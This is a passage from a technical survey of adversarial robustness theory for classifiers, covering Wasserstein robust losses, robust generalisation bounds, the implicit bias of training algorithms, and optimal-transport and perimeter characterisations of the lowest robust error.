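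Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for one class of distributions, descent can stop only at the global minimum. The inputs have a continuous distribution that looks the same in every direction from the origin, the labels are the signs of $w^*\!\cdot x$ for some unit vector $w^*$, and the boundary passes through the origin. With the squared penalty, and without any need for the smoothing, the gradient vanishes only at a single positive multiple of $w^*$, which is therefore the global minimum.

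The proof uses symmetry. Only points with score margins between 0 and 1 contribute to the gradient of the ramp loss, and the gradient can vanish only if the average of $yx$ over these points is parallel to $w$. Every $yx$ lies on the positive side of the true boundary, so the average cannot be parallel to $w$ if the angle between $w$ and $w^*$ is 90° or more. If the angle is smaller but not zero, the true boundary cuts the strip of contributing points at a slant, and the part of the strip on one side of the line through $w$ is a triangle. The triangle's mirror image across this line also lies in the strip, and the sideways contributions of the two cancel. The rest of the strip lies on the other side of the line, so the average is not parallel to $w$.

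### Surrogate losses that rank classifiers differently

The ramp formula works because it minimises over the scale of the weights. Taking an ordinary training loss and finding its worst case over the Wasserstein ball is a different procedure, and it can rank classifiers differently from the worst-case error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that the two rankings always agree only if the loss has one value for all correct predictions of a given label and a higher value for all errors, with the same difference for every label. "Always" here covers every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of measurable scoring functions. The hinge, logistic and cross-entropy losses all fail, because they keep changing as a correct score grows. (Cross-entropy is the standard loss for networks with several classes, and with two classes it is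 the logistic loss.)

Le and colleagues prove that, for these losses and any positive radius, a classifier whose worst-case error is arbitrarily close to 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than one whose worst-case error is 0. The result holds for every power of the distance and for a fixed radius per point.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 points, all with label $+1$ and very far apart. One classifier has score 0.001 everywhere, so it is always right, but its logistic loss is 0.6926. A second classifier has score 0 around 99 of the points, which counts as an error, and score 10 around the last. Its average loss is lower, at 0.6862, although its error rate is 99%. If the points are far enough apart, an adversary can hardly change either classifier's loss or error rate.

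The theorem compares arbitrary pairs of classifiers, so it doesn't imply that training produces a bad one. In the example, raising the first classifier's score everywhere would bring its loss close to zero. A restricted family may not allow this correction. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues for linear classifiers without an adversary, in which the minimiser of a convex loss has an error rate close to 1, although another linear classifier has an error rate close to zero.

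Computing the worst-case error directly would avoid surrogates, but the distances $d_i$ are hard to find for a neural network. Le and colleagues estimate them with a search that starts at each correctly classified input and moves towards several of the highest-scoring wrong labels. When the prediction changes, the search repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified input and the first misclassified one, and it keeps the closest error it finds. A linear program then divides the budget among the candidates, as in the knapsack problem. The estimated distances can be too long but not too short, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

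They tested 18 image classifiers with l-infinity distances. One network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 84.6% of clean images correctly. When each image could move at most 8/255, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 55.5%. Accuracy fell to 25.2% when the same limit applied to the root-mean-square distance, and to 12.9% when it applied to the average distance. In the last case, the adversary caused errors on a further 71.7% of the probability mass, which therefore moved an average distance of at most 11.2/255.

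Accuracy also depends on how the attack divides the budget. An earlier attack, which moves each image's whole probability to one place, left the same network with 46.7% accuracy under the root-mean-square limit. Using that attack to find candidates at two budgets, refining them by bisection, and then optimising how the budget is divided lowered accuracy to 31.4%.

Le and colleagues also looked for disagreements between losses in trained networks. They compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the ordinary test set. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy loss than the first network, for all three kinds of limit. To produce extreme disagreements, they then chose a single image for each pair of networks and treated it as the whole dataset. The network with the lower loss misclassified the image, while the other classified it correctly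 at every point the search tried. These selected cases confirm that the reversal can occur in trained networks, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

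## Whether a larger robust margin helps on new data

All the margins so far are measured on the training data. A classifier can keep every training point far from its boundary and still misclassify new inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an image network that, under attack, classified about 96% of its training images correctly but only 47% of its test images. This section covers when a large margin on training data implies a low robust error on new data. The classifiers are linear unless stated otherwise, and their boundaries pass through the origin.

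### Margin bounds and coin tosses

A generalisation bound limits the error on new data in terms of performance on the training data, assuming that both come from the same distribution. The limit depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well the family can fit coin tosses. Toss a fair coin for each of the $n$ training inputs, set $\sigma_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$ accordingly, and find the classifier whose scores agree best with the coins. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all tosses:

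$$\mathrm{Rad}=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

If a family can fit arbitrary coin tosses, a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence of a pattern in them.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, start from the standard margin bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of every classifier in the family on new data is at most its average ramp loss on the training data plus

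$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A classifier with a score margin of at least 1 on every training point has no ramp loss, so only these two terms remain.

Suppose that the weights have l2 norm at most $B$ and the inputs have l2 length at most $M$. The best agreement with the coins is then $B$ times the length of the vector $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$. The tosses are independent, so the cross terms in its squared length average to zero, and its average length is at most $M/\sqrt n$. The complexity is therefore at most $BM/\sqrt n$. A hard-margin classifier with l2 margin $\gamma$ has weights of length $1/\gamma$, so its error on new data is at most

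$$\frac{2M}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Strictly, we must fix $B$ before seeing the data, and allowing for a range of values adds a small term. With inputs of length 1, 10,000 training points and $\delta=0.01$, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the limit on the error from 25% to 15%. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. This is the usual argument that large margins help on new data.

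### What an attack adds

To bound the robust error, we replace every score margin by its worst value within the perturbation radius, $y\,w\cdot x-r\|w\|_*$. Yin and colleagues did this for l-infinity attacks, and Awasthi and colleagues extended the analysis to all lp norms. The coins now multiply the subtracted term too, so the quantity to maximise over the weights is

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i y_i x_i\Big)\;-\;r\,\|w\|_*\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\Big).$$

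The first part gives the ordinary complexity. In the second part, the average of the coins has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$ and is as likely to be negative as positive. When it is positive, the second part is never above zero. When it is negative, the second part is largest for the weights with the largest dual norm. The attack therefore adds at most

$$\frac{r}{2\sqrt n}\ \max_w\|w\|_*$$

to the complexity, where the maximum is over all weights in the family.

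For an l-infinity attack, the dual norm is l1. Among weights with l2 norm $B$, the l1 norm is largest when all $d$ weights have the same size, $B/\sqrt d$, which gives $B\sqrt d$. With 10,000 coordinates, the extra factor $\sqrt d$ is 100. If the family instead limits the l1 norm to $B$, the dual norm is at most $B$ and the factor disappears. It also disappears for l2 attacks when the weights' l2 norm is limited. For attacks in the $l_s$ norm and weights with a limited $l_p$ norm, Awasthi and colleagues give the factor as $\max\{1,\,d^{\,1-1/s-1/p}\}$. They recommend penalising a norm for which the exponent is not positive, such as the dual of the attacker's norm.

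A better proof could not remove the factor, because Awasthi and colleagues show that the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity, and also at least the added term divided by $\sqrt2$. However, Yin and colleagues cite a result by Cullina and colleagues that an attack does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers. This measure of flexibility depends on the number of weights, not on their size.

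How much the factor matters depends on the inputs. If all 10,000 coordinates of an input are about 1, its l2 length is about 100, so $M$ is already about 100 in the ordinary bound. An attack with radius 0.03 raises it to an effective 101.5. If only 16 coordinates are about 1 and the rest are zero, the length is about 4, and the same attack raises $M$ from 4 to an effective 5.5.

For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound with a further factor of about $\sqrt{3.6\,d\,(k+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number of hidden units. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is above 500. They consider the dependence on $d$ and $k$ a weakness and propose replacing it with a count of the different patterns of active units that the attacked training inputs produce.

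### When the attacker's dual norm is the wrong penalty

The advice to penalise the dual norm considers only the extra factor. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the limit $B$ also depends on the norm, because the family must be large enough to contain a classifier that fits the data. Suppose that some target weights $w^*$ give every input a worst score margin of at least 1 under an l-infinity attack. A training method that minimises the l1 norm, subject to the same condition on the training points, finds weights with l1 norm at most $\|w^*\|_1$. Up to constants and the confidence term, the robust error is then at most

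$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1\big(\|x\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+r\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\|x\|_\infty$ stands for the largest such norm among the training inputs. A method that minimises the l2 norm instead has the limit

$$\frac{\|w^*\|_2\big(\|x\|_2+r\sqrt d\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues compare the limits for sparse and dense vectors. The table gives the numerators for $d=10{,}000$. Here a dense vector has no zeros, a sparse one has 16 non-zero entries, and every non-zero entry has size 1. The number of training points needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of the numerator.

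| Target weights | Inputs | Smallest l1 norm | Smallest l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | $44{,}500+10{,}000\,r$ | $10{,}000+10{,}000\,r$ |
| Sparse | Dense | $71+16\,r$ | $400+400\,r$ |
| Dense | Sparse | $44{,}500+10{,}000\,r$ | $400+10{,}000\,r$ |
| Sparse | Sparse | $71+16\,r$ | $16+400\,r$ |

With a sparse target and dense inputs, the l1 norm is better with or without an attack. When both are sparse, the l2 norm gives the lower of the two limits without an attack, but the l1 norm gives the lower one once the attack radius exceeds about 0.14. The extra dimension factor is most harmful in this case.

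When the target is dense and the inputs are sparse, penalising the l2 norm gives a much better limit than penalising the l1 norm, even though l1 is the dual of the attacker's norm. The radius $r$ cannot be large enough to narrow this difference much. An input with 16 non-zero entries has a score of at most 16, and an l-infinity adversary can subtract $10{,}000\,r$ from it, so the target can be robust only if $r$ is below 0.0016. The attack then adds at most 16 to either numerator. At $r=0.001$ the numerators are about 44,500 for l1 and 410 for l2, so the limit is about a hundred times worse for l1.

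### Changing the algorithm or the parameters

Gradient descent is biased towards a small l2 norm, and other update rules have different biases. Steepest descent in a chosen norm takes the step of a given length in that norm that lowers the loss fastest. This is gradient descent for the l2 norm, coordinate descent for l1, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and sign descent for l-infinity, which changes every weight by the same amount.

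Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with infinitesimal steps and the exponential loss, steepest descent in a norm $\|\cdot\|_a$ drives the worst normalised score margin to its maximum:

$$\max_{w\ne0}\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i-r\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_a}.$$

This is the mixed-norm margin from before, with the algorithm's norm in place of l2. For coordinate descent and l-infinity attacks, both norms in the formula are l1, so the radius does not change the ranking of classifiers, just as with gradient descent and l2 attacks. Coordinate descent therefore finds the largest l-infinity margin at any radius below that maximum. For the two points $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(-1/2,-1/4)$, coordinate descent from zero changes only the first weight. It reaches the l-infinity margin of 0.5 even without an adversary, while gradient descent with radius 0.1 reaches only 0.432.

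The choice of algorithm does not matter when the radius equals the largest margin in the attacker's norm. Every classifier that still separates the perturbed data then has a worst score margin of zero, so all of them are maximisers whatever the algorithm's norm.

Gradient descent can also have an l1 bias if the linear classifier is parametrised differently. A diagonal linear network represents the same classifiers, but writes each weight as $w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$ and trains $u$ and $v$. Gradient descent on the robust loss is then biased towards a small $\|u\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2$. For a given $w$, this sum is smallest when $u_j^2=w_j$ and $v_j=0$ for each positive weight, and $u_j=0$ and $v_j^2=-w_j$ for each negative one, so its minimum is $\sum_j|w_j|$, the l1 norm. The proof assumes that the robust loss goes to zero, and shows convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions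 for the minimum. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that convergence to the global minimum can also be proved.

They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and a diagonal network on synthetic data with 512 coordinates and 64 to 1,024 training points. They trained and tested with l-infinity perturbations at a quarter of each dataset's largest margin. With dense targets and dense inputs, the three methods did about equally well without an attack. Under attack, when training data were scarce, the gap between training and test accuracy was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the other two. With a target of about four non-zero weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already ahead without an attack, and their lead grew under attack. With dense targets and sparse inputs, gradient descent could remain better even under attack.

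The last two results agree with the bounds, but the first does not, because the bounds predicted that l1 would do no better in the dense case. In that case, coordinate descent was more robust, but it did worse than gradient descent on clean test data when the training radius was half the largest margin.

Tsilivis and colleagues used sign descent in the image experiments because they found coordinate descent hard to run on networks. On small sets of handwritten 2s and 7s, with one hidden layer and l-infinity radius 0.2, robust test accuracy averaged over three runs was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent than with gradient descent. Both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and they differed little without an adversary. For convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent had the higher robust test accuracy, and its advantage tended to grow with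 the radius and with fewer training images.

These results show that the choice of algorithm affects robustness on new images, but they don't support a simple rule for matching the algorithm's norm to the attack. In a linear model, sign descent favours weights with a small l-infinity norm. Such weights can be dense, so sign descent should be the worst of the three choices against an l-infinity attack, yet it gave the best robustness on the smaller network.

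### Larger margins with more errors

The margin bounds suggest that increasing the robust margin should reduce the robust error. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) describes data on which the opposite happens. The first coordinate is $ys/2$, where $s$ is the distance between the classes, so it determines the label $y$ exactly. The other $d-1$ coordinates are independent standard Gaussian noise, and there are fewer training points than noise coordinates. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than $s/2$, so an attack never changes the true label.

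With so few points, the noise alone can separate the training data. Let $g$ be the largest l2 margin achievable on the noise coordinates, which is close to $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The classifier with the largest worst-case l2 margin has weight proportional to $s/2-r$ on the first coordinate and a weight vector of length proportional to $g$ on the noise coordinates. Training with a larger radius moves the points closer together along the first coordinate, so the classifier relies less on the signal and more on the noise.

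On a new input, the noise weights contribute nothing but random error. If the training radius is $r$ and the test radius is $r'$, the robust error is

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{(s/2-r)(s/2-r')}{g}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It rises with the training radius at every test radius, including zero.

One simulation by Clarysse and colleagues uses $s=12$, 1,000 coordinates and 50 training points, so $g$ is about 4.4. The table applies the formulas to these values with a test radius of 4.5. The input margin is how far an adversary would have to move a training point along the first coordinate to reach the boundary.

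| Classifier | Input margin on training data | Worst score margin, weights of length 1 | Robust error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | 6 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Trained without an adversary | 9.2 | 3.8 | 2% |
| Trained with radius 4.5 | 18.9 | 4.6 | 30% |

Both margins and the robust error increase down the table. Adversarial training makes the predictions less sensitive to the first coordinate only by making them depend more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to l1 attacks with a radius below $s/2$, and they describe the attacks that meet these conditions as "directed attacks", which efficiently remove information about the class.

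They found the same pattern with image networks. In one test, the adversary could darken or brighten a bird without changing the background. Adversarial training increased the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it with more. Training against motion blur on the birds and small black masks on CIFAR-10 images showed similar reversals. Poor tuning doesn't explain the result, because they had chosen the learning rate and weight penalty to minimise robust error on held-out data, and stopping early did not remove the effect. However, the result concerns small samples and visible changes, not the small lp perturbations that most robustness research considers.

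In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) ask whether adversarial training should continue until it reaches the largest robust margin. Their inputs are standard Gaussian in every coordinate, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The main simulations use 1,000 training points, 8,000 coordinates and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. They minimise the robust logistic loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the direction of the weights approaches the one with the largest mixed-norm margin.

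Reducing $\lambda$ increases this margin. But once every training point is robustly correct, further reductions substantially raise both the ordinary and the robust error on new data. Stopping gradient descent early avoids much of this increase. Training perturbations of 0.1 in every coordinate move about 8% of the points across the true boundary, which could act as label noise. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that cannot change the first coordinate, and the overfitting remained.

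They conjecture that sparsity explains the effect. The true classifier's smallest margin is tiny, typically about 0.001 with 1,000 training points, because some points have a first coordinate near zero. To increase the margin at such points, training has to put weight on many irrelevant coordinates. A stronger penalty makes the loss depend more on the average margin, so a few difficult points have less influence. In their simulations, the robust error closely followed the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm of the weights.

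Sparsity can greatly change a classifier's error under attack even when its ordinary error stays the same. Suppose the true weights are all on the first coordinate, and a classifier's weights have l2 length 1 with 0.9 on that coordinate. Its ordinary error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180°, or 14%, however the remaining weight is distributed. If four coordinates share the remaining weight equally, an attack that can change every coordinate except the first by up to 0.1 raises the error to about 18%. If all the other 7,999 coordinates share it equally, the same attack subtracts 3.9 from every score margin, which makes nearly every prediction wrong.

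Donhauser and colleagues also derived exact limits for the errors as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, with an l-infinity radius proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. They used the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which reduces training in many dimensions to an optimisation over a few numbers, such as the lengths of the weights along and across the true direction. The limits show that a positive $\lambda$ helps, and simulations with 1,000 points match them. In another experiment, flipping enough training labels to make the data inseparable reduced the robust error of unpenalised training, because there was no longer a largest-margin solution to converge to, but a well-chosen penalty still did better.

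Consider linear regression trained without an adversary and tested under an l2 perturbation of radius 0.4 that leaves the true output unchanged. With two coordinates per training point, the formulas give the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm a mean squared error of 0.50 on clean data and 0.77 under attack. The best penalty lowers the error under attack to 0.75 but raises the clean error to 0.52. With eight coordinates per point, the same exact fit has an error of 1.09 under attack, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. These calculations cover only the smallest-norm fit. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) examines whether any method that fits its training data exactly can be robust, and notes that some such methods achieve the best possible rate of ordinary error.

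The margin bounds don't exclude any of these examples, because they assume only that the weights and inputs have limited norms and place no condition on $n$ relative to $d$. For standard Gaussian inputs, the input length $M$ is about $\sqrt d$, and no classifier has an l2 margin much above $1+\sqrt{d/n}$. The main term of the bound, $2M/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, is therefore at least about $2\sqrt d/(\sqrt d+\sqrt n)$. This exceeds 1 whenever $d>n$, so the bound is true but rules out no error rate. When $d>n$, a large margin is also poor evidence that the labels depend on the inputs, since Gaussian inputs typically allow a margin of at least about $\sqrt{d/n}-1$ whatever their labels. For 1,000 points in 8,000 dimensions, this is about 1.8.

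### How large a Wasserstein ball has to be

Transport costs can also give a guarantee on new data. If a Wasserstein ball around the training data contains the true distribution, then every classifier's expected loss on new data is at most its worst-case loss over the ball. An attack that moves each new input by at most $r$ changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most $r$, so if the ball's radius is increased by $r$, the bound also holds under the attack.

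In high dimension this requires a large ball. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on the unit cube and the cost is the l-infinity distance. The region within distance $t$ of a training point has volume at most $(2t)^d$, so $n$ such regions cover at most half of the cube if

$$t\le\tfrac12(2n)^{-1/d}.$$

At least half of the true probability is therefore further than this from every training point. With 100 coordinates and a million training points, the distance is 0.43, so the ball needs a radius of at least 0.21. Every point of the cube is within 0.5 of its centre, so this ball is nearly as uninformative as one that lets the adversary rearrange the data freely. Halving the distance would take $2^{100}$ times as many points.

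For linear classifiers, the ball does not have to contain the true distribution. With the hinge or logistic loss, the worst case over a ball of radius $\rho$ is the average training loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$. By the Rademacher argument, the expected loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most $2BM/\sqrt n$ plus a confidence term, for weights with l2 norm up to $B$. With an l2 cost, a radius of $\rho=2M/\sqrt n$ therefore covers the main term. With an l-infinity cost and inputs between 0 and 1, the corresponding radius is $2\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$, or about 0.09 for 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions.

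This faster rate requires linear scores, a loss with limited slope, and bounded inputs. It also requires either a lower limit on the norm of the weights or a small constant added to the bound, because the confidence term does not vanish as the weights shrink.

A radius of this size may not select the largest margin. The norm penalty is guaranteed to give the hard-margin classifier when the total budget $n\rho$ is below the largest margin $\gamma$. But with $\rho=2M/\sqrt n$ the total budget is $2M\sqrt n$, which is at least $2\sqrt n\,\gamma$ because $\gamma$ cannot exceed $M$. For Gaussian inputs with more coordinates than training points, $\rho$ itself exceeds $\gamma$. The maximum-margin classifier then has a penalised hinge loss of $\rho/\gamma$, which is higher than the loss of 1 from setting all weights to zero.

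## Unrestricted classifiers when the data distribution is known

The margin bounds for linear classifiers depend on a restricted family of classifiers and a finite sample. Suppose instead that we know the data distribution exactly and can assign the label $+1$ to any region of the input space. The adversary can move each input by up to $r$ but cannot change its label, and we use the 0-1 loss.

The smallest margin stops being useful when the classes overlap. Suppose half of the inputs are positive and drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are negative and drawn from one with mean $-1$ and the same standard deviation. Both densities are nonzero everywhere, so some correctly classified data lie arbitrarily close to any boundary. Every classifier that uses both labels then has margin zero, even if we leave out misclassified points, as the generalised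 margin for finite datasets does. Robust error can still rank these classifiers, and its lowest possible value depends on how much of the two classes the adversary can make indistinguishable.

### Pairs that no classifier can get right

If a positive and a negative input are at most $2r$ apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two inputs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived an exact formula from this observation in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

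Suppose that the two classes are equally common, and pair all the positive probability with all the negative probability. A pair costs 0 if the adversary can move its members to a common point, and 1 otherwise. Let $C$ be the lowest average cost of any pairing. This is an optimal transport cost from one class to the other, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits transport from the original data to the perturbed data. The formula is

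$$\text{lowest robust error}=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

No classifier can do better, because for a share $1-C$ of the pairs in the best pairing, the adversary can move both inputs to the same point, and any classifier then misclassifies at least one of the two.

For a finite dataset, some classifier does exactly this well. Suppose we draw a line between every positive and negative point that can meet. Any classifier must misclassify some perturbation of at least one end of each line. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line equals the largest number of lines that share no ends, which is the number of meeting pairs in the best pairing. If we set aside the points in this smallest set, no remaining positive point can meet a remaining negative one, so a classifier can label everything within $r$ of the remaining points correctly.

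For example, let $r=1$, with positive points at 0, 5 and 10 and negative points at $-1$, 1 and 20. The point at 0 can meet both $-1$ and 1, but a pairing can use it only once. The best pairing has one meeting pair out of three, so $C=2/3$ and the lowest robust error is $1/6$. A classifier attains this error by misclassifying only the point at 0.

For general distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues use the duality theory of optimal transport instead of the graph theorem. If the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, the formula gives only a lower bound.

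### Overlapping normal distributions

In the example with means $-1$ and $+1$, suppose the adversary moves every positive input down by $r$ and every negative input up by $r$, for some $r<1$. The two classes are then normally distributed with means $1-r$ and $-(1-r)$. The best classifier for these distributions has its boundary at 0 and error $Q(1-r)$, where $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$. The attack does not depend on the classifier, so no classifier has a robust error below $Q(1-r)$. The classifier with its boundary at 0 attains this value, because it fails on exactly the positive inputs below $r$ and the negative inputs above $-r$.

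The minimum error is $Q(1)=0.159$ without an adversary and $Q(0.5)=0.309$ at radius 0.5. At radius 1 the adversary can make the classes identical, so the minimum error is 0.5.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that linear classifiers remain optimal in several dimensions when the classes have opposite means and the same covariance. The best weight direction can depend on the perturbation radius $r$. For example, suppose the means are $\pm(1,\,0.5)$, each coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the perturbations are l-infinity. The adversary can reduce each coordinate of the mean by $r$, so for $r$ up to 0.5 the best weights are proportional to $(1-r,\ 0.5-r)$.

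| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0.5)$ | 13.2% | 32.7% |
| $(1,\,0)$ | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Gradient descent followed the same rule on the two-point dataset, at half the scale. In that case the l2 norm came from the algorithm, whereas here it comes from the circular shape of the noise. If the adversary's norm matches the shape of the noise, the same classifier is best at every radius.

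### The bound on images

The formula also gives a benchmark for trained networks. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They computed the l2 distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs at most $2r$ apart, and found the best pairing with a standard matching algorithm. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than the bound, and the gap widened with the radius, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training failed to converge beyond a radius of 3.8 for digits, 4.8 for clothing and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

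Part of the gap may come from using a sample. An unrestricted classifier can fit the sample, so the lowest error on the sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error on the distribution. In the normal example with $r=0$, no two sampled inputs coincide, so the formula gives zero for any sample, while the true value is 0.159. The image bounds are valid for the images used, but they may be well below the lowest error any classifier could achieve on new images.

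### Robust error as ordinary error plus a perimeter

The transport formula gives the lowest robust error but doesn't describe the boundary that achieves it. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) rewrite the robust error of any classifier in terms of its boundary.

Let $A$ be the region with label $+1$. An input causes a robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the other region is less than $r$ away. Therefore

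$$\text{robust error}(A)=\text{ordinary error}(A)+r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(A),$$

where $r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(A)$ is the probability of the second case. It adds up the positive data in a strip just inside $A$ and the negative data in a strip just outside. The identity is exact for every radius and every measure of distance. (Bungert and colleagues let the adversary move an input by strictly less than $r$, which avoids some technical problems with measurability.)

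For a small radius, both strips have width $r$, and $\mathrm{Per}_r(A)$ is close to the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data:

$$\mathrm{Per}_r(A)\approx\int_{\partial A}p(x)\,dS .$$

Here $p$ is the total density of both classes, $\partial A$ is the boundary, and the perturbations are l2. For any other norm, the dual-norm formula for distances gives strips of width $r\|n\|_*$, where $n$ is the l2 unit normal to the boundary. In the plane, a diagonal boundary therefore adds about 1.41 times as much adversarial error under l-infinity perturbations as a vertical one of the same length and density.

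In the normal example, the boundary is the single point 0, where the total density is 0.242. At radius 0.1, the approximation gives a robust error of $0.159+0.1\cdot0.242=0.183$, and the exact value is $Q(0.9)=0.184$. At radius 0.5, it gives 0.280, below the exact value of 0.309, because the density of each class rises towards its mean.

Bungert and colleagues also show that, as with ordinary perimeters, the values of $\mathrm{Per}_r$ for the union and intersection of two regions add up to no more than the values for the two regions. This lets them replace the region with a function that gives the probability of answering $+1$, and obtain a convex problem with the same minimum. Applying a threshold to a solution gives an optimal region, so a randomised classifier has no advantage when there are two classes.

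### Short boundaries and large margins

A low perimeter and a large margin both keep the boundary away from data, so adversarial training tends to place the boundary where inputs are rare. But the margin depends only on the point closest to the boundary, while the perimeter depends on how much data lies within $r$ of it.

Suppose two classifiers, G and H, make no errors without an adversary. G has 0.1% of the data at distance 0.05 from its boundary, H has 10% at distance 0.1, and all other data are at least 1 away. H has the larger margin, but at a perturbation radius of 0.2 its robust error is 10%, compared with 0.1% for G.

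The perimeter also stops mattering once the boundary is far enough from the data. If an empty gap wider than $2r$ separates the classes, every boundary at least $r$ from all the data has perimeter zero. Adversarial training therefore need not put the boundary in the middle of the gap, just as training with a fixed radius need not find the linear classifier with the largest margin.

When the classes overlap, a boundary with a lower perimeter can have a lower robust error despite a higher ordinary error. Suppose that 75% of the inputs in the normal example are negative. By the same shifting argument, the best boundary is at $\ln 3/(2(1-r))$, which is 0.55 without an adversary and 1.10 at radius 0.5. Moving the boundary from 0.55 to 1.10 reduces the total density there from 0.18 to 0.13. At radius 0.5, this move lowers the robust error from 24.0% to 22.3% and raises the ordinary error from 12.7%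 to 14.8%.

### When the radius shrinks to zero

A Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible ordinary error for the distribution. There can be several, because an input for which both labels are equally likely can be given either one. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that as the radius shrinks to zero, every sequence of best robust classifiers has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

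The perimeter thus matters only when several boundaries tie for the lowest ordinary error. If only one boundary has the lowest error, adversarial training with a tiny radius finds it, however dense the data are around it. Similarly, in the finite-sample theorem for small transport budgets, the margin matters only among classifiers with the fewest errors. The perimeter theorem, however, assumes l2 distances, a bounded domain, and a total density that stays above some positive constant. The last assumption rules out an empty gap between the classes, the case in which the margin is most informative.

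The theorem also requires that we can reach the smallest limiting perimeter by changing the Bayes region by an amount that is negligible compared with $r$. A smooth boundary and continuous densities are sufficient. An example from Bungert and Stinson shows what can happen when the densities jump. Its inputs lie between $-2$ and 2, with these densities:

| Interval | Negative class | Positive class |
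|---|---|---|
| $-2$ to $-1$ | 3/16 | 0 |
| $-1$ to 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5/16 |

Every boundary from $-1$ to 1 gives the lowest ordinary error, 1/4. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at $-1$ and 4/16 elsewhere. For a small positive radius $r$, however, the robust error is $\tfrac14+\tfrac{5}{16}r$ for the boundary at $-1$ and $\tfrac14+\tfrac{4}{16}r$ for a boundary well inside the middle interval. To obtain the perimeter of 3/16, the boundary would have to move left by at least $r$, which adds more ordinary error than the smaller perimeter saves. The condition fails here, and the best robust classifiers need not approach the one with the smallest limiting perimeter.

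### More than two classes

With more classes, the adversary can bring larger groups of inputs together. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, extend the transport formula to groups with at most one input from each class. After the adversary moves the data, the best classifier chooses the class with the most probability at each location. The adversary therefore minimises the sum of these largest probabilities over all locations, and the lowest robust error is one minus this minimum. In the earlier example of three equally likely classes that could all reach the origin, the minimum is 1/3 and the error is 2/3.

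With three classes, looking at pairs of points is no longer enough, and randomisation can help. In one example, three equally likely classes each have one point, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side $1.9r$, and the adversary can move each point by an l2 distance of up to $r$. It can make any two points meet, but not all three, because the centre is about $1.1r$ from each corner. A deterministic classifier can therefore be robust on only one point, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that picks between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two points can meet has an expected error of only 1/2, if the adversary cannot foresee its choice. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can send half of each point's probability to meet each of the other two.

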